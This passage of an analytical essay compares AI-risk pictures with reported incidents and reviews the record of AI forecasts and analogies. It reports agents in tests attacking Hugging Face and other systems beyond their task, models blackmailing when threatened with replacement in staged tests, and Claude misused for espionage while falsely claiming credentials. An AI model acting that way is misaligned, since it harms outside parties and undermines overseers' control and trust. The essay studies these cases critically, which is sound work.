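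People chose the targets, and their motive was one that states often have. But the case fits less well with the claim that only a few states and companies will hold the most capable AI. The group did not build the model or control the company that did. It only needed access to a product, which Anthropic could end by closing the group's accounts. Claude was also not wholly reliable, since it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

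AI can also play a much smaller part in a state's abuses. Lyngaas's *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* describes an OpenAI report about a Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT like a diary. The official's entries described a covert campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad, in which operators allegedly posed as American immigration officials. People made the threats, and the campaign could probably have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

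Military targeting is a more consequential use. In its 2026 war with Iran, the American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Palantir had earlier claimed a role in targeting in Ukraine. Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare* quotes an account in which a military spokesman says that AI helps analysts narrow down what they need to examine, under a rigorous, lawful process. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 human-rights groups, objects that such systems leave only a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out.

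Both could be right, since an officer may have to approve every strike and still have too little time to check the recommendation. Settling the matter would require knowing how often officers rejected the system's suggestions and how often the suggestions they accepted were wrong.

An analyst quoted by Euronews (2026) expected the United States to keep using Claude or another chatbot in its operations after its experience in Venezuela and Iran, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The same article mentions a preprint from King's College London in which chatbots playing a war game almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. These were only threats in a game, but they suggest that an obedient adviser could push a leader toward escalation without having any aim of its own.

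Claims about military AI can also be advertising. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on a Chinese firm that boasted of tracking more than 100 American warships by cross-checking large amounts of ship and flight data. American officials and former intelligence analysts doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications. If the claim is even partly true, a private company can now do some of the work of an intelligence agency, which again means that more organizations have such capabilities than the obedient-tool picture implies.

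### A false report about a ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that the military "swung into action with plans to intercept the vessel".

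According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and officers treated it like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

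The chatbot did what the analyst asked but was unreliable, and nobody involved appears to have had a bad motive. Thorne's warning that a military AI is dangerous if it is wrong and people trust it fits this case better than either picture. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because the standard format hid that the conclusion came from a chatbot.

The analyst missed the error, but other officials caught it just in time. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

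The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other articles repeat CNN's account, so they do not confirm it independently. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

### The predictions beside the cases

The first two rows of the table give the predictions, and the others give the cases that can be compared with them most directly.

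| Picture or case | Who started it | Apparent motive | How suddenly | Who could stop it, or did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | The machine | Survival | Almost at once | Nobody, short of a war |
| Obedient tool | A person giving orders | Power, profit or rivalry | As fast as that person wants | That person or a strong opponent |
| Hugging Face attack | Agents working on a test | Learning how the scorer worked | Two months of warnings, then a few days | OpenAI, which noticed too late |
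| Anthropic's tests | Models that mistook real systems for a simulation | Completing the test | Unnoticed for up to three months | Anthropic, after reviewing its records |
| AISI's test | Agents working on a test | Completing the test | Within four days | AISI, about an hour after discovery |
| Espionage campaign | A group linked to the Chinese state | Spying | In stages, with people making key decisions | Anthropic, by closing accounts |
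| Chinese ship | An analyst who trusted a chatbot | Producing intelligence | Discovered shortly before the boarding | Officials who checked the report |

The Skynet picture fits the Hugging Face attack in one important way. AI systems took harmful steps that nobody had ordered, and some of them recognised that these steps were outside their task. The picture differs from the attack in nearly every other way. The agents were not one machine, they did not appear to be fighting for survival, and their operators could still switch them off. Models have resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, but in scenarios that researchers had staged.

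The obedient-tool picture correctly predicted that states would use AI for spying and war, and that people would choose the targets. It does not explain why agents would attack a company without being told to. It also leads people to look for a bad order, but the analyst in the ship case gave none.

Neither picture includes hundreds of agents cooperating to understand a scoring rule, or a safety test that harms an outside company. In both, somebody knows that an attack is under way. In Anthropic's case, neither Anthropic nor two of the three victims had noticed.

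How much the Hugging Face attack should worry people depends on what would have prevented it. If the agents would have behaved well with solvable tasks and a clear list of forbidden actions, the attack was mainly an engineering failure. If they would still have found some other reason to exceed their instructions, the attack is stronger evidence for the argument about rogue AI. Researchers could test this by repeating the tasks under different conditions in a properly sealed environment.

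### Which incidents become public

A count of known cases cannot show which danger is more common, because people learn about some kinds of harm much more easily than others. Suppose AI contributes to 1,000 harmful events in a year. In 50, agents exceed their instructions, and in the other 950, people misuse AI or trust a wrong answer. If the public hears about 80% of the first kind and 4% of the second, it will hear about 40 cases of agents exceeding their instructions and 38 of the other kind. Cases of agents exceeding their instructions would make up just over half of the known cases but only 5% of all cases.

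These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect a bias in this direction. An agent that breaks into another company attracts press coverage. A government that successfully uses AI to watch its critics has strong reasons to keep it secret, and because the software has not malfunctioned, the case may never be recorded as an incident. OpenAI learned about the Chinese official because he or she used ChatGPT. It would not have detected an official who used a model on the government's own computers. The known cases therefore probably understate the danger from obedient AI, although they would also omit a rogue system that hid its actions well.

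Databases do not solve this problem. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-written summary and covers the break-ins at all three organisations together. Counting entries would therefore give one incident, but counting victims would give three. Neither count would include the many times an agent did its work without trouble, which companies have little reason to report.

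The worst cases of agents exceeding their instructions also arose in tests, and many involved asking models to attack something with safeguards removed, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. But testers look harder for problems than most customers do, so an agent that exceeded its instructions in an ordinary business might go unnoticed for longer.

Developers supply most of the evidence, and they have an interest in how it looks. Some commentators suspected that the disclosures were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face case, because the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI did and METR's team examined about 1,300 transcripts. AISI also had no product to sell. A company could still exaggerate or play down parts of a real incident.

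METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the warnings in May and the later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment other than free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. METR also acknowledged considering, while drafting and editing, whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

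Early accounts can be wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for the test answers and may not have regarded this as cheating. A month later, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and quoted agents that knew the attack was outside their task. Anyone who compared the two pictures with the case in July would have assumed a different motive.

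METR has since called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents, which it thinks could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. They could start with the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI acknowledges that it trained the research agents while other agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The research agents may therefore have learned in training that this was a useful way to finish a task.

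## Stories written as forecasts and how they have scored

Neither Skynet nor the obedient tool comes with dates or probabilities, so people can compare real incidents with them only loosely. Some writers, however, have written stories about AI as forecasts. A careful forecaster states assumptions, dates the events, says how likely they are and later checks the results. A novelist need do none of this, and a failed prediction need not spoil a story. According to the British magazine Big Issue, Asimov liked to recall his story "Everest", in which he predicted that nobody would climb the mountain. It came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit.

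### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky examined whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. Choosing people famous for being right would have biased the answer toward yes, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who became famous because readers enjoyed their stories.

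He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score them. In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. It took none from their fiction, so the scores measure the writers' judgement when they were speaking for themselves, not whether the plots of their novels came true.

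Arb and its contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to support it). Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last three columns leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

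| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, all | Hit rate, technology only | Hit rate, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. He also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein contradicted himself about the common cold, writing in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would conquer it.

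Karnofsky found Asimov's forecasting record quite impressive, Clarke's solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's poor. He concluded that the overall record was "fine", and that forecasts about AI deserve more trust because the forecasters weigh evidence and state probabilities, which the novelists did not do.

A few months later, the programmer Dan Luu objected in *Futurist predictions* (2022) that a near miss is still a miss. If all the cases in the table's fourth column count as misses, the overall hit rates fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu would exclude only the ambiguous cases, so his figures would lie between these and the original rates. He also would not have scored some of the "right" answers, such as a statement that something "may well" happen and a string of questions about computers in professional sport, because neither could have turned out wrong.

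A forecaster's score can depend heavily on the grader's rules. Peter Diamandis, a business partner of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list as written and got 7%. By Luu's standards, the three novelists would still do much better than the professional futurists he examined, the best of whom scored 10%. Karnofsky's claim that the novelists were not guessing blindly therefore holds up, but their hit rates are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts that name a year and a number.

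Forecasts are also hard to score when they come without probabilities. Karnofsky mentions a review of *The Year 2000*, a well-known book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener did not state how confident they were, so readers cannot tell whether this was a good result. It would be if they had given each forecast a 45% chance, but one researcher thinks they were claiming 90 to 95% confidence, in which case they were badly overconfident.

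Luu found that accurate predictors knew their subjects in depth and studied their own mistakes. He admits that he picked the predictors from memory because they had done well, so he could have mistaken some luck for method. The finding is still a reason to look at a scenario whose authors follow AI closely and have published their errors.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its research while it races other American companies and a Chinese one, DeepCent. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI takes over all the company's programming and then becomes superintelligent.

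Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published an earlier forecast of this kind, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it close to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so this assessment is not independent.

Kokotajlo and colleagues extrapolated trends, ran wargames and asked experts for comments. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, and when they reached an ending they discarded the draft and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. After finishing the bleak ending, in which the race continues, they added a more hopeful branch in which the company slows down.

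In February 2026, two of the scenario's authors compared it with what had happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The table gives some of the predictions.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 (starting from 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
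| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they added that the figure was closer to 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

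The scenario's final surge begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends at the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 / 0.65), so the surge would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so in February they moved the surge to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

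The 65% depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. In the footnotes to the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they averaged within each category first so that computing power would not dominate. This gave 58 to 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the method that made their scenario look worse, which is some reassurance about their motives.

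Another result concerns METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. The time horizon for coding at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecast's model. But the graph in the original publication contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as its curve showed.

### The newest figure

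On 10 November 2026, the same group announced that AI was now ahead of the scenario in one respect, its effect on the pace of progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario reaches five months later.

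The new figure concerns how much AI accelerates AI research at a single company, whereas the earlier ones compare the scenario with a range of results such as test scores and revenue. It therefore does not replace the 75%. Progress could be behind the scenario on those results overall but ahead of it on research acceleration, which matters more for an intelligence explosion.

If METR is right, the story was more accurate on this point than its authors' later mathematical model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the probability of a speedup this large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

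Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who generally agrees with the move toward earlier dates, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

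Technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. He reports that in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. His objection does not directly contradict METR's estimate, since agents could speed up research through many short tasks without being able to complete long ones. But it is a reason not to treat the scenario's task lengths as a description of office work.

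### Marking one's own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading shows that *AI 2027* contained claims specific enough to be proved wrong. They published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so critics can average them differently or dispute an outcome, which most storytellers never make possible.

But people who grade their own forecasts also choose how to measure them. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked AI's contribution to software research as behind pace mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. A comment on the AI Futures Project blog concedes that this arguably grades the scenario too harshly. The bias here seems to have lowered their own score, but another group might revise a starting estimate in its own favour.

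The percentage also assumes that reality is following the scenario's path, and measures only how fast. If AI progress stalled at a stage the story leaves out, a good score for 2025 would have given no warning. The score also doesn't test the most frightening part of the story. A reader of the LessWrong version observes that test results and revenue could be graded rigorously, but nobody can yet grade a claim that a model is "aligned" in the same way.

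In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, which *AI 2027* had also overestimated. The same forecasters underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had expected much too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. So although *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, it was closer than many of the more cautious forecasts.

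Its authors moved their expected dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, brought them forward again, with Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. November's update brought the dates forward once more. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but when the dates move by a year or more within months, planning around any one of them is unwise.

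An outside grader can avoid some of these problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted very capable AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that openly published models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria to suit the outcome.

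### A fictional AI called Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against treating stories as evidence. One of the three parts of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from people's, and that once it is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

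The story gives readers a concrete example of a catastrophe that the rest of the book describes in general terms. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so a flaw in Sable's particular plan would not refute the book. Even if the plan would work, that would not show that a real AI would want to carry it out.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that stories take the place of evidence. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and write that their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world. They point to the chapter on why training would go wrong. It contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company training an AI called Mink but, they say, practically no research on real models.

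The book's online appendix lists real cases, including the blackmail tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour looks human, not alien. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits every observation and so predicts nothing, because they can explain away any good behaviour as an act, just as a suspicious person could take a colleague's homemade cookies for a plot to poison the office.

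Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the book. One argued that some dangers may not appear until AI is much more capable, so a logical argument can justify concern before any experiment could confirm them. He added that when researchers do provoke bad behaviour in a test, people dismiss the test as artificial. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

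The logical defence is sound within its limits, but it doesn't make the parables evidence about AI. A dialogue between aliens can make a claim easier to understand without making it more probable. Whether training produces the preferences that developers intend is a question about real neural networks, and experiments on weaker systems provide some evidence, even if they can't settle it.

Barnett and colleagues rely on comparisons themselves. They liken future AI to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which cannot take over the world, and conclude that people will have time to notice and fix problems. The cookie example works because people have long experience of colleagues who bring food, but they have no comparable experience of AI more capable than themselves.

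Events since their essay support one of their views and cast doubt on another. They expected the realistic dangers to resemble known faults such as reward hacking, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to understand a scoring system. They also trusted developers to find and patch faults as they arose, but OpenAI's fix in early July held for only a few days.

### Fiction for military planners

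Some military thinkers recommend fiction without claiming that it predicts anything in detail. In *AI in Fiction and the Future of War* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022), David Benson, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, argues that stories can draw planners' attention to uses of AI they would otherwise overlook. His favourite example is the web comic *Seed*, in which an AI coaches an anxious young woman to be more confident. Benson was already collaborating on real AI coaching, but he says he did not fully grasp the idea until he read it in a story.

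Benson also mentions Jules Verne, who anticipated the influence of submarines, and H. G. Wells, who wrote about air war years before 1914. These are impressive hits, but Benson doesn't count the misses, an omission that Luu also found among professional futurists. Verne was writing after a submarine had sunk a ship in the American Civil War. His prediction might rate a 3 on Arb's scale, the score for a speculative claim that follows a trend.

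Benson acknowledges that fiction can do harm, because strategists can mistake a good story for a prediction or even a strategy. He thinks armed forces are so taken with AI pilots that they neglect software that could automate their paperwork today. Fictional machines also tend to have impossible abilities, such as seeing the future, which make a program that recognises a dog in 98% of photographs look unimpressive.

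His evidence consists of examples and his own experience. A proper test would give half the planning teams a commissioned story and the other half a plain briefing with the same facts. Specialists could then judge the threats each team listed without knowing which material the team had received. Researchers could also ask the teams how confident they were. The experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the story would make the threats feel closer, but this could happen even if the planners had chosen the wrong threats.

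### When a story helps a forecaster

A forecaster who writes a story has to say what happens between now and the predicted event. Someone who predicts only "superintelligence in 2027" need not decide how far ahead the leading company will be, but *AI 2027* gave the leader a margin of 3 to 9 months. By early 2026 its authors could see that the real margin was at most two months. In the story's hopeful ending, OpenBrain slows down for safety's sake, which a company that is barely ahead has less room to do.

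A weak step can be as hard to spot in a forecast made of equations as in a story. A comment on the LessWrong version of the grading quotes Alexander's review of an influential model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about 4-fold (1.3⁵) at the assumed rate and 243-fold (3⁵) at 200%. Luu had criticized the same model for resting on a guess about hardware prices, but that guess turned out to be one of its better parts.

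The detail that makes a story checkable does harm when it also makes the story more convincing, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on the conjunction fallacy. The title of *AI 2027* had a somewhat similar effect. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people at most tasks, but their median estimates were later. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings.

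The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives such an AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in every later year. A story set in 2027 has the best chance of getting the date right, yet the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI won't have arrived by the end of that year. A reader who remembers the story but not the probabilities will be far more confident in the date than the story's author.

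A second ending reduces this effect somewhat, since nobody can remember both endings as what happened. But the two endings of *AI 2027* share nearly all their premises until they split. Showing what follows if agents stay unreliable on long tasks, as Naam's figures suggest they might, would require a third story that diverges much earlier.

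## Which analogies help to forecast AI

*AI 2027* extrapolated trends in AI itself. Many other forecasts start from past events, such as the spread of electricity, the nuclear arms race, or the rise of one species at the expense of others. Unlike the plot of a film, these events are evidence about how the world works, but whether they tell us anything about AI depends on what AI has in common with them.

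### How an analogy supports a prediction

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light, and turn on an axis, and several of them have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses this argument to explain terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. The known similarities between two cases are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the familiar case that may or may not hold in the new one. Someone predicting by analogy claims that one of these facts, in this example the presence of life, also holds in the new case.

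Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties for swans as "has the same length as" has for lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that lines of equal length do. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse therefore proposed that, in the familiar case, the predicted feature must be causally connected to the features that the two cases share. She added that no known difference between the cases may remove an essential part of that connection. For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, which is conserved. On Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved.

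The encyclopedia calls these conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour, crooked path and noise. He knew of no causal link between these properties and electricity's attraction to pointed metal, but he correctly predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. Franklin also wanted the prediction tested, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." People who forecast AI's effects on a whole society can't run the experiment first, so they need a causal link more than he did.

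An analogy's usefulness also depends on how strong a conclusion it has to support. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument suggestive because he claimed only that life on other planets was possible. John Stuart Mill was less impressed, because people knew so little about the planets that they could easily have missed a decisive difference from Earth. Both points apply to AI. An analogy may be good enough to show that a danger deserves study but too weak to support a predicted date or probability.

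### Why films come to mind first

People are good at recognising a sound analogy but much worse at thinking of one. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, gave 30 students 32 short stories to read. In one, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

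About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. Some new stories had similar characters but a different chain of causes. In one, an eagle gives a hunter some feathers, and he then kills her with an arrow fitted with them. Others had the same chain of causes but different characters. In one, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell its attacker the computers it wanted, and receives a promise of peace.

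The stories with similar characters reminded students of the original 78% of the time, compared with 44% for those with the same causes. But when the students rated how well one story would let them draw conclusions about the other, the stories with the same causes scored 4.40 out of 5 and those with similar characters scored 2.80.

The rating instructions warned students against superficial resemblances, which may have influenced the result. Gentner and colleagues removed the warning in a later experiment, and overall the ratings in their studies depended mainly on shared causal structure. The experiments examined what people consider a good analogy, but did not test whether people who follow such judgements make better predictions.

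Other psychologists objected that people remember laboratory stories differently from things they care about. *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval* (2014) addressed this by using popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to find an analogy to argue for a course of action. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 70% used the relevant film when the situation looked like the one in the film, but only 30% did when it had the same structure but looked different.

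The Terminator probably appears in so many conversations about AI partly because it is a thinking machine, so other thinking machines bring it to mind. Wiener's bottle factory, which bankrupts its owner by maximising output, has more in common with an agent that misuses a scoring system, but it doesn't look like a computer. The first analogy people think of is therefore likely to be the one that most obviously resembles AI, and they have to search for one with the right causes.

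### Choosing a precedent for Vietnam

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that political leaders use historical analogies to make decisions, not just justify them afterwards. He studied the American decision in 1965 to go to war in Vietnam, for which the main analogies were Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu.

Britain and France gave in to Hitler at Munich in 1938 and faced a larger war a year later. The Korean War suggested that American troops could save a non-communist South, but also that China would join the fighting if they pushed too far into the North. Korea can therefore explain both why President Johnson sent troops to Vietnam and why he rejected more extreme measures. George Ball, a senior State Department official, preferred the precedent of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. His colleagues pointed out how the United States differed from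 France but paid less attention to how Vietnam differed from Korea, where the war had begun with an open invasion rather than a guerrilla campaign.

Reviewers found Khong's interviews and declassified documents persuasive, especially on why officials rejected certain options. But it is easy to see that Korea was the wrong precedent when you know how the Vietnam War ended. Ball's success with one analogy also does not show that he had a reliable method. Vietnam itself later became a precedent, and Jeffrey Record has written about how over-reliance on Munich and Vietnam can harm American policy.

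Officials make the same mistake in less dramatic decisions. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied only on the port of Milford Haven in Britain, the most comparable site it could find. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

### Testing a more careful method

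Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether a fixed procedure would make people better at forecasting from analogies. They used eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and gave experts three to six possible outcomes for each of the eight.

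Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could remember, listed the similarities and differences, and rated each conflict's similarity to the new one from 0 to 10. They also chose the outcome on the list that was closest to what had happened in each old conflict. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome chosen for the conflict that the expert had rated most similar as the forecast.

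The table gives the results from their 2004 working paper, averaged over the eight conflicts.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Expert thought of one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert thought of two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

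Neither long experience as a conflict specialist nor discussion with colleagues improved the forecasts. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study of unaided forecasts, in which experts were right 28% of the time when they were highly confident and 41% of the time when they were not. In 22 cases, experts ignored their own analogies and predicted something other than the procedure did. They were right in 25% of these cases, compared with 45% for the procedure.

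The improvement from 32% to 46% is encouraging but uncertain. Most of it comes from two conflicts, the dispute over the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport, and the average gain in the other six was only about 5 percentage points. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Experts who could remember several similar conflicts may have been better forecasters anyway, so the last two rows of the table do not show that thinking of a second analogy would help everyone.

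The method is also harder to apply to AI, because nobody has experience of sharing a planet with a more intelligent species, whereas many people have lived through several pay disputes. People have seen new software arrive at work, so if the result carries over at all, it most supports forecasts about ordinary uses of AI and least supports forecasts about superintelligence.

### The choice of reference class

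A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate the outcome of a new one. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a school course with a small team. Everyone guessed that preparing their proposal would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague how similar teams had fared. The colleague said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

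It was obvious in that story which past projects to use, but it is less clear which past cases to compare with AI, and the choice can decide the forecast. For example, someone asking whether AI will make the economy grow many times faster could compare it with technologies used in almost every industry, such as electricity and computers. These made people much richer, but growth in the leading economies stayed at a few per cent a year. Robin Hanson has instead used a class containing the arrival of farming and of industry. He estimates that each made the world economy grow more than fifty times as fast as before.

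Say that the first class implies a 2% chance of such an acceleration and the second a 50% chance. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of belonging with electricity gets

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

Someone who considers the two classes equally suitable gets a forecast of 26%. The two people may agree on every historical fact and still reach very different forecasts.

Hanson's class is also flawed because it contains only changes that did speed up growth, so putting AI in it assumes part of what the forecaster wants to find out. A class of technologies that left growth much the same has the opposite flaw. Choosing the class by its causes before looking at the outcomes is safer. The relevant cause here is probably a technology's ability to replace people in most kinds of work, including the work of improving the technology itself. Electricity lacked this ability, and it is disputed whether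 AI will have it.

### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies that people use for AI. Maas sorts them into analogies for what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a judge, a weapon) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Several of them lead to opposite predictions, such as that AI will help workers or replace them, and that it will concentrate power or help people resist it.

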